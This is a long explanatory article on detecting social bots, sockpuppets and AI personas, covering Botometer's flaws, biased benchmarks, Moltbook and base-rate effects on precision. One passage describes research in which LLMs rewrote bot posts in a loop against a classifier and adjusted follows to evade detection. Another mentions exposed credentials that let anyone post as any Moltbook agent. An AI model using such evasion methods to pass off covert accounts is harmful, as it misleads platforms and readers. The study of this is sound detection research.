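# Detecting AI personas: what research on social bots and sockpuppets offers platforms where AI accounts are meant to supply the content

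## Bots, sockpuppets and AI personas

Bot detection means identifying which accounts on a social network are run by software rather than people. Researchers have worked on it since about 2010, mostly on Twitter (now X), and have mostly assumed that automated accounts that present themselves as human are meant to mislead. That assumption is wrong on a growing number of services whose operators want AI accounts to post. On a few of these services, people are not supposed to post at all.

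A *social bot* is a social media account that software runs, wholly or in part, whether it posts earthquake alerts or imitates a voter. A *sockpuppet* is one of several accounts that a single *controller*, the person or organisation running them, presents as separate people. Sockpuppetry doesn't require software, since one person can run several accounts by hand. An *AI persona* is an account with a name, a character and a posting history whose content comes from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to write and converse. These categories overlap. Software usually does the posting for an AI persona, which makes it a social bot too, and AI personas are also sockpuppets when one controller presents several of them as unrelated people.

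Research on bots and research on sockpuppets began separately. Twitter's open API (an interface through which programs read and write data) let computer scientists collect millions of public posts, and around 2010 they began searching them for automated accounts that spread spam or pushed political slogans. They looked for signs of automation, such as how often an account posted, at what hours, and how bare its profile was. Sockpuppets were at first a nuisance for forum moderators. Wikipedia's volunteer editors, who ban people for using several accounts to fake agreement, kept a public record of cases, and researchers used it to test whether writing style could reveal that accounts shared an author. The two lines of work came together after the 2016 US presidential election, during which the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, had paid staff to run accounts that posed as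 Americans. Some of those accounts used automation and many didn't, but the press tended to call them all bots.

LLMs then made bots easier to build. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) contrasts older bots, which needed a programmer to write elaborate rules and assign each account a role in the network, with LLM-driven bots, which start from a short prompt and adjust their behaviour as they go. Written-out rules tend to produce regularities that a detector can pick up, and a prompt probably produces fewer of them.

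### Covert AI accounts on human platforms

On ordinary social networks, controllers who use AI often do not disclose it. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found half a dozen AI-generated influencers on Instagram with roughly 1 million followers in total. The accounts had posted fake photographs of the influencers with celebrities to attract followers. All but one also had a profile on Fanvue, a subscription site that permits AI personas, where followers could pay for explicit pictures. Most of the Instagram profiles did not disclose that the influencers were AI-generated, and the controllers seem to have worded the Fanvue biographies to partly conceal it too.

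Only the controller of such an account necessarily knows the truth about it. Indicator could establish that the women were synthetic, but pictures don't show whether an LLM or a person wrote the captions and answered the messages. Instagram's staff can consult login and device records that outsiders never see, but they too have to infer the answer. In August 2026 the company announced that it would limit the reach of unlabeled profiles that feature an AI-generated person, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles*. The rule works only to the extent that the company can find those profiles.

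### Agent-only platforms

An *agent-only platform* is one whose rules let only AI accounts post. The best known is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, which are LLM-based programs that can take actions such as sending messages or publishing posts without a person approving each step. Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, opened it in late January 2026. It looks much like Reddit, with topic boards called submolts, comments with nested replies, and votes that move content up or down. People may read everything as observers.

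Most of the agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, free software by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. According to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026), OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, where it can manage files and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, and the user directs the agent to join Moltbook. The agents therefore run on thousands of private computers and connect to Moltbook through an API. They return without further prompting because their task lists include an instruction, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, to fetch a file from moltbook.com and follow it if at least four hours have passed since the last check. An agent's posts depend on its model, instructions, memory and any recent requests from its owner.

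The forum grew fast. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) collected its public activity from the first post to 31 July 2026 and counted 3,251,763 posts and 17,746,686 comments, written by 183,565 accounts across 7,240 submolts. In June the site claimed some 2.9 million registered agents, so on these numbers more than nine in ten had never posted or commented. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) gives the platform's own count of submolts as 20,479, which suggests that most of them were empty.

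Even among the active accounts, about three quarters never commented on anything, compared with a little under 60% on Reddit in the first half of 2008, which Di Ciocco and colleagues chose as a comparable stage of growth. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.84 for activity in an early snapshot of 6,159 agents, where 0 means that every agent is equally active and values near 1 mean that a handful do nearly everything. In the larger crawl described in *Form Without Function* (2026), which runs to 9 March, one post in ten carries a spam flag.

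Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr. It did not disclose the price. The site remains open under Meta's ownership.

Chirper.ai, an older agent-only platform, differs in that its own software runs the accounts, which matters for detection. It launched in April 2023 and resembles Twitter. A person writes a short description of a character and has little to do after that. According to *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), each agent has a memory of its past posts and actions, and at every step the software prompts the LLM to choose an action, such as posting, replying, liking, following or searching the web. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports roughly 70,000 agents and more than 140 million posts between May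 2023 and April 2024, or about 2,000 posts per agent.

### Mixed platforms

On a *mixed platform*, people and sanctioned AI personas post side by side. The sanctioned personas come either from the company or from its users, who build them with tools that the company supplies. (Mixed and agent-only services together are *AI-persona platforms*, since on both of them AI personas are an intended source of content.)

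Butterflies is a small example of a platform with user-made personas. A reporter for the German technology site heise online, in the article *Butterflies*, asked the app for a girl with dark brown hair, freckles, a 1990s style and the strength of Pippi Longstocking. The resulting profile, Ria, immediately posted a captioned picture of an old American car. The developer, Butterflies AI, advertises the app on Apple's App Store as a social scene where people and AIs share moments and leave comments, and also promotes private chats with an AI that sends photos.

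Character.AI, whose users build chatbot characters and talk to them, added something similar to its mobile app in August 2025. According to ETCentric's *Character.AI Launches AI-First Social Platform Named ‘Feed’*, the app had more than 20 million active users at the time, and their characters could now publish AI-generated videos and other content to a scrolling feed with comments, follows and likes.

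Meta has tried both sorts. It first supplied the personas itself, giving them names like "Liv" and "Brian" and ordinary-looking profiles on Facebook and Instagram. The journalist Jason Koebler, in a passage that Willison (2025) reprinted, wrote that almost all users had ignored them and that they had all stopped posting about ten months before the backlash. The backlash came in January 2025, after a Meta vice-president told the Financial Times that he expected AIs to interact on Meta's platforms much as standard accounts do. Readers then found the old profiles and objected so strongly that Meta deleted some of them, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Purges AI-Generated Facebook and Instagram Accounts Amid Backlash* (2025).

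In July 2024, Meta also began letting users in the United States build AI characters through AI Studio (Meta, 2024). Anyone could keep a character private, share it with friends, or let strangers find it and chat with it on Instagram and Messenger. These characters are mainly conversation partners, so they are a borderline case under the definition. Meta has since paused teenagers' access to them worldwide while it builds a new version, as announced in an update dated 23 January 2026 to its post *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025).

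Instagram belongs in two categories because it hosts both AI characters that Meta supports and synthetic influencers whose operators hope users won't ask whether they are AI. The categories describe how an account came to be on a service, so one service can fall into several.

### Who knows what an account is

| | Platform company | Controller | Outside researcher | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
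| Covert AI account (Instagram influencers) | Infers from internal records | Knows | Infers from public posts | Sees whatever the controller discloses |
| Agent-only, agents on owners' machines (Moltbook) | Knows which agents an owner has claimed, not who composes a post | Knows | Sees posts, times and claimed status | Has the site's rule to go on |
| Agent-only, agents on the company's machines (Chirper.ai) | Knows | Knows the description, not every choice the software makes | Can rely on the design of the service | Can rely on the design of the service |
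| Mixed (Butterflies, Character.AI's Feed) | Knows for personas made with its tools, infers for the rest | Knows | Depends on labels | Depends on labels |

How well a company can tell whether an AI wrote a post depends mostly on whose machines generate the text. If the company's own servers produce every post, as on Chirper.ai, it can tell from its records. Moltbook can't tell from its records, because posts arrive through an API, and a person's request can look the same as an agent's.

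For about its first week, Moltbook was in a worse position than the table shows. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz, a cloud security company, had found exposed credentials on the site that would have let him pose as any agent and edit any existing post. Until Moltbook fixed the flaw, even an honest owner could not vouch for what appeared under their agent's name. Nagli added that there was no way to verify whether a given post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

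Outside researchers can study Moltbook's agents through public data, but no field in that data names the language model, the prompt or the owner's part in a post. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) holds 175,886 agent profiles with their descriptions, follower counts, timestamps and a field that shows whether a human owner has claimed the agent. The post records in *Form Without Function* add a verification status (verified, pending, failed or bypassed). Both datasets are missing comments. The Archive has about 1.2 million up to 14 April, while the crawl in *Form Without Function* had already gathered 6.7 million by 9 March. Even that crawl is partial, because Moltbook's API does not page through deep threads. The accuracy of any measurement of an agent's habits from such data therefore depends on how many of its comments are missing.

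### Four questions inside "bot detection"

In older studies, researchers could ask only whether an account was a bot, because on a human platform the answer usually settled several other questions. The accounts in a spam network were automated, had one owner and acted together, and nobody was typing their posts. With AI personas, any of these facts can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

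An *account-level classifier* tries to answer the question "Is the account AI?" by scoring one account at a time as automated or human. On a human platform, this question is central. On an agent-only platform, the expected answer is yes, so investigators look for people who have slipped in. On a mixed platform, an account can be innocent whether it is AI or human. Readers may still care a great deal whether there is a person at the other end, so the more useful question there is whether the account is what its profile claims.

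Who controls an account still matters on platforms where AI accounts are legitimate, because permission to run one AI persona is not permission to run five hundred that pose as strangers to one another. If anything, it matters more, since LLMs make extra accounts easy to create. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook in its first days. Such agents are only loosely "sockpuppets", as nobody presents them as people, but a reader who takes forty agents with one owner for forty independent voices makes the same mistake as someone fooled by sockpuppets.

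*Coordination detection* means finding groups of accounts whose actions are too alike to be independent. It does not depend on what the accounts are, which makes it attractive for a platform where all of them are AI. *MoltGraph* (2026) provides a dataset of Moltbook's activity over time for this purpose. However, near-identical behaviour is weaker evidence of coordination among agents than among people, because agents vary less. In the MoltGraph dataset, a submolt named crab-rave has 4,332 comments on just 11 posts. One controller might have arranged that, but it might also be what happens when many unconnected agents run the same software on similar models, visit every few hours and find the same thread at the top of the page. Investigators therefore need a new way to judge whether agents are acting independently.

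Whether an account acts by itself or on a person's orders hardly matters on a human platform, because a scam is no different whether someone typed it or scheduled it. On an agent-only platform it may matter more than anything else, because visitors come to see what the agents do when left alone. A post about machine consciousness, for example, is mildly interesting only if the agent produced it unasked. A *human-prompted account* is one that its controller presents as an autonomous AI although a person orders or writes its posts. An owner may write a character once and do nothing more, suggest a topic now and then, dictate a post, or use the agent's credentials to post personally. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* concedes that its data cannot separate autonomous agents from human-directed or human-operated ones, and concludes that claims about "emergent agent behavior" need tempering.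 Some researchers have used the times at which agents post to try to tell them apart. The problem nearly vanishes on Chirper.ai, where the person's part ends with the description.

So when AI accounts are allowed to post, the first question matters less, but the second and third are about as pressing as before. The fourth is nearly new, and methods designed for Twitter offer little help with it.

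### Measuring a detector

Testing a detector requires *ground truth*, reliable knowledge of what each account is. On human platforms, researchers have got it by paying people to label accounts, using accounts that a company suspended, or buying fake followers. Each method favours bots that somebody could already recognise or buy. A company that runs its own personas already has ground truth for them. Di Ciocco and colleagues treat every Moltbook account as an "observed agent" because they cannot learn what lies behind it. That is sensible for a study of communities, but it means their data cannot be used to check whether a detector is right. Researchers can get ground truth on a small scale by running their own agents.

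A detector makes a *false positive* when it flags a person as a bot, and a *false negative* when it passes a bot as a person. Most detectors give each account a score, and whoever uses the detector chooses the threshold above which an account is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more bots but also flags more people. Which error is worse depends on what happens to flagged accounts, since wrongly putting a small label on a person's profile does much less harm than wrongly deleting their account.

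*Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are flagged correctly. It depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of accounts in the population that are of the kind sought. Take 100,000 accounts of which 1% are AI, and a detector that catches 90% of AI accounts and wrongly flags 5% of people. It catches 900 of the 1,000 AI accounts. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 people. Precision is 900 out of 5,850, about 15%, so five in every six accusations are false. If half the accounts are AI, the same detector with the same error rates has a precision of about 95%. In general, with base rate b, catch rate c and false-positive rate f:

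precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

On an agent-only platform, the formula can give a high precision that means little. If 99% of accounts are AI, a program that flags every account as AI has a precision of 99% without distinguishing any account from another. Someone trying to find the 1% who are people faces the same problem as in the first calculation, except that the false positives are now agents mistaken for people.

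*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a detector scores a random AI item above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers like it because it doesn't depend on the threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare. It doesn't depend on the base rate either, which is easy to forget when reading a headline result. The detector in the example above would ordinarily have an AUC above 0.9, but at a base rate of 1% it would be wrong about most of the accounts it flagged.

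## Classifying single accounts

The detector in that example is an account-level classifier. Social scientists have used one such program, Botometer, far more than any other. Researchers at Indiana University released it in May 2014 as BotOrNot and later renamed it. It had served more than a million requests by the time Davis, Varol and colleagues described it in *BotOrNot* (2016). Many later news stories about bots swaying elections or spreading doubt about vaccines trace back to Botometer scores.

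### How Botometer scores an account

Researchers train classifiers on accounts already labelled as bots or people, and those labels can be wrong. Botometer's team drew on a public collection that by 2019 held 57,155 accounts labelled as bots and 30,853 labelled as people. The labels came from many research groups, not all of which defined "bot" the same way. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, traced the largest batch of "bots" to a study of spammers from 2009 and 2010. The researchers who ran that study had never claimed the accounts were automated.

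Next, a program reduces each account to a long list of numbers, called features. Botometer computes more than 1,000 of them. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study that used the tool, sorts them into six groups: profile data, friends, network, timing, language and emotion. Some features are simple, such as the date the account opened or the number of tweets per day. Others take more work to compute, such as the median number of followers among the account's contacts, or statistics on who retweets whom.

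The model is a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes/no questions about the features (does the account tweet more than 50 times a day? is it less than a month old?) that ends by classifying the account as a bot or a human. The training program picks the questions that best separate the labelled bots from the labelled people, and it gives each tree a different random part of the data so that the trees don't all make the same mistakes. The raw score for a new account is roughly the share of trees that classify it as a bot.

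Botometer then rescales this share into a "bot score" between 0 and 1, which its website shows on a scale from 0 to 5. The rescaling assumes that about half of all accounts are bots, far above estimates for Twitter. From version 3, the tool therefore also reported a "complete automation probability", which assumes 15% instead. By Bayes' rule, evidence that makes an account 80% likely to be a bot when half of all accounts are bots makes it only about 41% likely when 15% are.

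Researchers have used very different Botometer scores as the cut-off for calling an account a bot. The Pew Research Center chose 0.43 for a large study in 2018, and Keller and Klinger chose 0.76 in their study of the followers of German political parties. The most common choice is 0.5. Many researchers used a single cut-off even though Botometer's website advised against using any one number to separate bots from people.

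The first version had an AUC of about 0.95 in its makers' tests, and version 4, from 2020, reached 0.99. The makers warned that the first figure would overstate future performance because the accounts it was based on were already old.

### Checking the flags

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer version 3 on accounts that almost anyone could identify as human or bot at a glance. They used members of the US Congress and the German parliament as the humans, and self-declared bots, mostly from Botwiki, a site that collects creative ones. They added a set of accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled and used in training. A script requested a score for each of the 4,134 accounts every day from March to June 2019.

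The AUC was 0.85 over the whole collection, 0.93 for separating the American politicians from bots, and about 0.77 for the German ones, so the tool did worse outside English. AUC doesn't account for the base rate, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled their data to make 15% of the accounts bots, the share that Botometer's makers had estimated for Twitter, and applied Keller and Klinger's cut-off of 0.76. Only 59% of the flagged accounts were then bots, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. When the humans were German politicians, 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed about 90% of the bots.

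The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the Botwiki-type bots scored above the cut-off on at least one day and below it on another, as did 7% of the German politicians and fewer than 1% of the American ones. A researcher who collected scores one week could not expect to get the same list of bots the next.

Gallwitz and Kreil ran similar checks and found obvious errors. In April 2018, Botometer scored 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter above 0.5. A year later the figure was 0.4%, possibly because Botometer's developers had since added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans. In May 2019, the tool flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots, and classified 61% of the bots on Botwiki as human.

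Politicians and laureates are not a fair sample of Twitter, so Gallwitz and Kreil also examined the kind of accounts the tool flags in actual research. Keller and Klinger had reported that bots made up 9.9% of the followers of German parties during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same cut-off and got 51.8%, or 270,572 accounts. They sorted these by score, took every 2,500th one and examined these 109 accounts by hand, looking at the tweets, their timing, the software that had sent them and the conversations with other users. They found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted exactly once, which was enough for a near-maximal score. Others had been inactive for years or had shared their progress in a phone game.

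They then did the same with a study of vaccine tweets by Adam Dunn and colleagues, who, unlike most of their peers, shared their list of 197,971 "bots". Of the 121 sampled accounts that still existed, 116 showed no sign of automation. Many belonged to doctors and public health researchers tweeting under their own names, and at least two were listed for retweeting an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog. The other five used some automation, such as a feed of job openings, and had nothing to do with vaccine propaganda.

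The result is damning for those two studies, but it doesn't prove that social bots don't exist, which is roughly the conclusion Gallwitz and Kreil draw. Finding none among 109 accounts is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts being bots, or over 7,000 of the 270,572. Gallwitz and Kreil also examined only flagged accounts, so they could measure the tool's precision but not identify the bots it missed. Inspection by hand finds clumsy automation, but it might miss an account that an LLM runs well, posting at sensible hours and answering when spoken to. This probably mattered little for data from 2017 to 2019, but it matters more now.

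Their theoretical objection seems to me harder to answer. To decide whether an ambiguous account is a bot, a classifier needs some assumption about how common bots are. If researchers then count the flagged accounts to estimate how common bots are, their result partly reflects that assumption. Lowering the cut-off from 0.76 to 0.5 raises the estimated share of bots among the German followers from 51.8% to 67%. This circularity would not matter if bots and people had clearly separate scores, but the scores overlap heavily.

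Botometer's makers replied to some of these criticisms, suggesting that some of the German politicians' accounts might really have been partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians the tool had flagged and found one whose account copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. Version 4, a more substantial response, replaces the single forest with an ensemble of specialised ones for different kinds of account. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that it performs better, although their complaints about language, timing and the vague target still stand. A survey of the field, *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), repeats the makers' own case that the tool is easy to reach, popular and extensively validated in the field. For the last point, the makers cite researchers who had applied it in their studies. But applying the tool validates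 it only if someone checks the flagged accounts, and it did poorly when people checked them in the cases above.

Researchers disagree less about practical advice than their tone suggests. *Social Bots* (2023), a guide that recommends Botometer as one of the best existing tools, concedes that the tool still has trouble with accounts unlike those in its training data. The guide first recommends labeling a batch of accounts from the setting being studied and training a new classifier on them. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser likewise want researchers to check a sample by hand before trusting any count.

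### Benchmarks that one question can solve

While Botometer struggled, other teams were reporting almost perfect results on public collections of labelled accounts, using far more elaborate models. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) examined why those results were so good. One of the most widely used collections, cresci-2017, mixes ordinary accounts with fake followers and several types of spam bot. A deep neural network that reads the tweets classifies it essentially perfectly, but Hays and colleagues found two yes/no questions, either of which alone classifies 98% of the accounts correctly.

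One of the two questions works because the human accounts came from an earlier Italian project on detecting natural disasters from tweets, and all of them had tweeted the word "earthquake". A model trained on this collection can score 98% by learning how the human accounts were selected, without learning anything about bots. For another popular collection, caverlee-2011, a handful of questions gave 91%. Hays and colleagues found the same pattern in almost all the collections they examined.

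Models did poorly on collections they had not seen, even after training on all the others together, which should not have happened if bots were just easy to recognise. Sorting the bots by type, as version 4 of Botometer does, did not solve the problem, since simple rules could identify which collection a spam bot or a fake follower had come from. Each group of researchers had gathered its accounts in its own way, and the classifiers were picking up those differences.

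The labels may also be biased, because in most collections people judged by eye which accounts were bots. Hays and colleagues cite experiments in which labellers were more likely to call an account a bot when they disagreed with its opinions. They recommend training a very simple detector on the same data as any complex one. If the two score about the same, the data is probably too easy to be a good test.

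### Adding the follow network

A controller can rewrite a bot's biography in a minute but has less influence over which accounts follow it, so the generation of classifiers after Botometer makes much more use of the network. Researchers represent each account as a point and each follow as a link between points. A *graph neural network* starts with each account's own features and, over several rounds, blends in the features of the accounts it is linked to. After two or three rounds, the numbers that describe an account also reflect the accounts around it, so an account with an innocent profile starts to look suspicious if it is surrounded by spammers.

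Two large datasets, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22, made this practical because they record who follows whom. TwiBot-22 is much bigger, with around 700,000 labelled accounts for training. *What Does the Bot Say?* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) compared nine detectors on both. BIC, which combines text with the network, had the best accuracy on TwiBot-20, at 87.6%, while Botometer reached 53.1%, about the same as random guessing. Scores were lower on TwiBot-22. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 73.1% for BotPercent, a mixture of profile, text and network models, and from 81.6% to 62.3% for SGBot. Every account SGBot flagged there was a bot, but it found only a quarter of the bots.

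Botometer's accuracy on TwiBot-22 looks better, at 75.5%, but only 44% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Comparing it with the other detectors is also unreliable, because the share of bots in the test seems to differ. The share implied by precision, catch rate and accuracy is about a fifth for Botometer and one half for several of the others.

### Accounts that an LLM writes

Feng and colleagues also tested LLMs both for detecting bots and for helping them evade detection. For detection, they gave the LLM an account's profile, posts and list of follows as plain text. They fine-tuned several copies of ChatGPT on 1,000 labelled accounts, each with a different part of this information, and combined the outputs by vote. The ensemble correctly classified 89.9% of accounts in TwiBot-20 and 76.9% in TwiBot-22, better than any of the older detectors.

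They then used LLMs to disguise the bots in TwiBot-20. One method told the model to rewrite the account's text so that it sounded genuine. Another also showed it similar posts by real people. The most effective text method was a loop in which a separate classifier scored how bot-like each version was and the LLM revised it to lower the score. The LLM also chose accounts for the bot to follow or unfollow, and unfollowing accounts that made it look like a bot helped more than following ones that made it look genuine. GPT-4 judged that the rewritten posts mostly kept their content, so the bots could still serve their purpose.

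Changing both the bots' posts and their follows reduced the accuracy of BotRGCN, a graph neural network, from 73.7% to 57.1%, but reduced the ChatGPT ensemble's only from 89.9% to 85.0%. The ensemble may have done better partly because the disguise left the profile alone, and an LLM can't easily change an account's opening date or follower count. The experiment is now dated, since the rewriting models were LLaMA 2 and the ChatGPT of the time, and the bots were from 2022 or earlier. X had also closed its free access for academics, which made the experiment hard to repeat on newer accounts.

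In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) built bots from scratch instead of disguising old ones. They wrote 169 characters by hand, all fans or critics of the winner of an invented song contest, and used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extend these to 45,745 accounts with 77,037 tweets. They then scored the accounts with Tiny-BotBuster, a standard random forest classifier that is right about 90% of the time on ordinary data. The average bot score was 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.43.

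On a scale from 0 to 1, a spread that wide around that average is possible only if most scores are close to 0 or 1. So the classifier apparently confidently judged more than half of the accounts to be human and confidently flagged most of the rest, although one model had written all of them from the same sort of prompt.

The accounts passed even though they didn't write like people. They used first-person pronouns about twice as often as either real people or real bots on X, and nearly four times as many hashtags as people. Their tweets contained almost no emotional words, while a typical human tweet has several. Telling the model to be emotional, or giving it examples, narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Tiny-BotBuster had learned to detect older bots, which differ from people in other ways. A classifier trained on these accounts would probably detect them easily. Ng and Carley used one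 model at its least random setting and made no serious effort at evasion, so a determined controller could probably produce more convincing accounts.

More recent detectors train directly on LLM-driven accounts, for which two collections exist. Fox8-23 has 1,140 real accounts that posted LLM-written text on Twitter and 1,140 human ones. BotSim-24, which Qiao and colleagues published in 2025, has 1,000 human accounts and 1,906 bots from a simulation in which LLMs post and interact over many rounds. BotSim-24 is much harder for older designs. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 11 earlier detectors on both collections. BotMoE, which combines profile, text and network, correctly classified 93% of the accounts in Fox8-23 and 66% of those in BotSim-24. LMBot, which transfers what a graph model has learned to a language model, fell from 90% to 49%. One graph method, CACL, did well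 on both, with 98% and 97%.

TRACE-Bot, the detector that Wang and colleagues propose, has two channels. The first feeds the account's written profile, such as its name and biography, through GPT-2, an early LLM, which turns it into a list of numbers. The second combines the numerical parts of the profile with two less common kinds of evidence: how repetitive the account's activity is, and how strongly two AI-text detectors score each tweet for signs of machine writing. To measure repetitiveness, the program writes the account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply, and compresses it like a zip file. The more the string shrinks, the more repetitive the account. A small neural network then uses both channels to classify the account, with an accuracy of 98.46% on Fox8-23 and 97.5% on BotSim-24.

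Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the data to see what each contributed, and the results invite some suspicion:

| What the classifier sees | Accuracy, Fox8-23 | Accuracy, BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Tweets only (AI-text scores) | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Sequence of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

A classifier that uses only the profile does as well as the whole system or slightly better. On BotSim-24 the sequence of actions is close to useless, and adding all the evidence about what the accounts do and write makes the classifier a little worse. This looks a lot like the earthquake problem. The human half of Fox8-23 comes from collections made between about 2017 and 2019, before LLM-driven accounts were around, so its human and bot accounts come from different periods. The people who built the BotSim-24 simulation gave its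 bots their profiles, and a classifier can reach 99% by learning how those profiles look. Neither collection can show whether it would recognise LLM-driven accounts that somebody else had set up. Wang and colleagues say they have not tested the system on other platforms, other languages or older kinds of bot.

### When most accounts are AI

Even if a classifier's error rates held up outside its own benchmark, its usefulness would still depend on the share of accounts that are AI. Suppose two services with 100,000 accounts each use the earlier detector, which catches 90% of AI accounts and wrongly flags 5% of people. AI accounts make up 5% of the first service, as might be the case on an ordinary social network, and 95% of the second.

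| | 5% AI | 95% AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI accounts it flags | 4,500 | 85,500 |
| People it flags | 4,750 | 250 |
| AI accounts it passes as human | 500 | 9,500 |
| People it passes as human | 90,250 | 4,750 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 99.7% |
| Share of "human" verdicts that are right | 99.4% | 33% |

On the first service, about half of the detector's flags are wrong, but an account it passes is almost certainly a person. On the second service, flags are nearly always right, but two out of three "human" verdicts, which readers there would want to rely on, are wrong.

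With b, c and f as in the formula for precision, the share of "human" verdicts that are right is

(1 − b)(1 − f) / ((1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − c))

The term b(1 − c), the AI accounts that the detector misses, makes "human" verdicts unreliable. Before LLMs, designers of bot detectors often accepted a modest catch rate to avoid accusing people. When most accounts are AI, the catch rate has to be extremely high. For nine in ten "human" verdicts to be right on the second service, the detector would have to catch 99.4% of the 95,000 AI accounts, missing at most about 530. None of the systems above does that without also flagging large numbers of people.

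### Classifiers on AI-persona platforms

The features also change meaning, which adds to the difficulty posed by the base rate. Many of the old signs of a bot, such as an empty biography or a missing picture, were signs of neglect. On a service such as Butterflies, the company's software fills in every profile, so those signs disappear. A classifier could no doubt learn to recognize the company's profiles very well, much as TRACE-Bot seems to have learned the profiles in BotSim-24, but the company already has a list of those accounts.

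Behaviour is no more stable as a feature. *Form Without Function* matches sudden changes in the activity of Moltbook's agents to changes in the instruction file they fetch from the site. Comments peaked at 2.2 million a day in early February 2026. About a week later the agents were writing almost 150,000 posts a day and fewer than 10,000 comments. A rewrite of the file on 1 March halved the number of posts. Posting volume and the ratio of posts to comments are standard features in bot detection, but here they mainly reflect which version of the file was current. A classifier trained in the first week of February would have been out of date a week later. A mismatch between an agent's profile and its posts is not grounds for suspicion either, since about 98% of agents never post in a community that matches their own biography.

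The labels in the Botometer collection, TwiBot-22 and Fox8-23 train classifiers to tell ordinary people from accounts covertly placed among them. A sanctioned persona isn't hiding in that way, so there is no reason to expect it to behave like a fake follower. On an agent-only platform, the accounts to find are the human-prompted ones. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) argues that methods for telling humans from bots can't be applied directly there, and uses the regularity of posting times instead. No large collection of known human-prompted accounts exists for training a classifier in the usual way.

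Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, trained the closest thing to a classifier that separates agents from people. They used five boards that exist under the same name on both Moltbook and Reddit (consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and offmychest, a board for confessions). From these they collected everything posted from 27 January to 9 February 2026, which came to 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit. They labelled the Moltbook text as AI and the Reddit text as human, and trained on equal numbers of each. The features were word frequencies and measures of style, including the share of emotional words, reading difficulty and pronoun use.

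The best model classified 95.2% of unseen texts correctly, with an AUC of 0.991. When Goyal and colleagues trained on four of the five topics and tested on the fifth, accuracy stayed between 89% (trading) and 95% (technology). Hiding giveaway words such as "moltbook" and "submolt" lowered the accuracy of the version that uses only word frequencies by half a percentage point, so the model does more than spot such words. Agents swear less than a tenth as often as Redditors, use fewer emotional words and, in their posts, write "I" about 70% less often.

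That last finding conflicts with Ng and Carley, whose simulated accounts used the first person twice as much as people do. The two groups of accounts had different models and prompts, and one was reflecting on consciousness while the other was cheering for a singer. LLM-driven accounts don't seem to share one fingerprint, so a detector trained on one population may rely on the wrong signals in another.

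Goyal and colleagues describe their classifier as a way of telling Moltbook from Reddit on these boards, and they have not tested it as a detector of AI accounts on human platforms. It scores single texts. Averaging the scores of all the texts by one account could give an account-level classifier, but they did not try this. The labels are also uncertain, because the two weeks include the period when anybody who found Moltbook's exposed credentials could have posted as any agent, and nobody knows how many Reddit comments come from an LLM. A version that uses only style gave about 1% of the Reddit texts a probability of 0.9 or more of coming from Moltbook. Some of those are probably mistakes, but others may be LLM-written.

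Using such a model to search Moltbook for texts that read like Reddit might find someone who types posts by hand and submits them under an agent's name. It would miss the more common arrangement, where the owner tells the agent what to write about and the LLM writes it. It might also miss typed posts, since people who pretend to be agents presumably don't write the way they do when confessing something on Reddit.

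On a mixed platform, how accurate a classifier looks depends heavily on who runs it. Imagine a service with 100,000 accounts, of which 60,000 are personas made with the company's own tools. The company can exclude those without a detector. Suppose 2,000 of the 40,000 accounts that claim to be people, or 5%, are covertly AI. The detector from the table would then be right in about half of its flags, as on an ordinary social network. An outside researcher who can't see which personas the company made has to score all 100,000 accounts, and the results will look much better because most of the flags will land on personas that nobody was trying to hide.

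## Detecting AI-written text

A researcher who sees only public posts can examine the text alone, without profiles or follow networks. An AI-text detector gives a passage a higher score the more it resembles LLM output. Most detectors work in one of two ways. Some measure how predictable the passage is to a language model, which requires no labelled examples. Others are classifiers like Botometer, but trained on labelled texts instead of labelled accounts.

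### Measuring predictability

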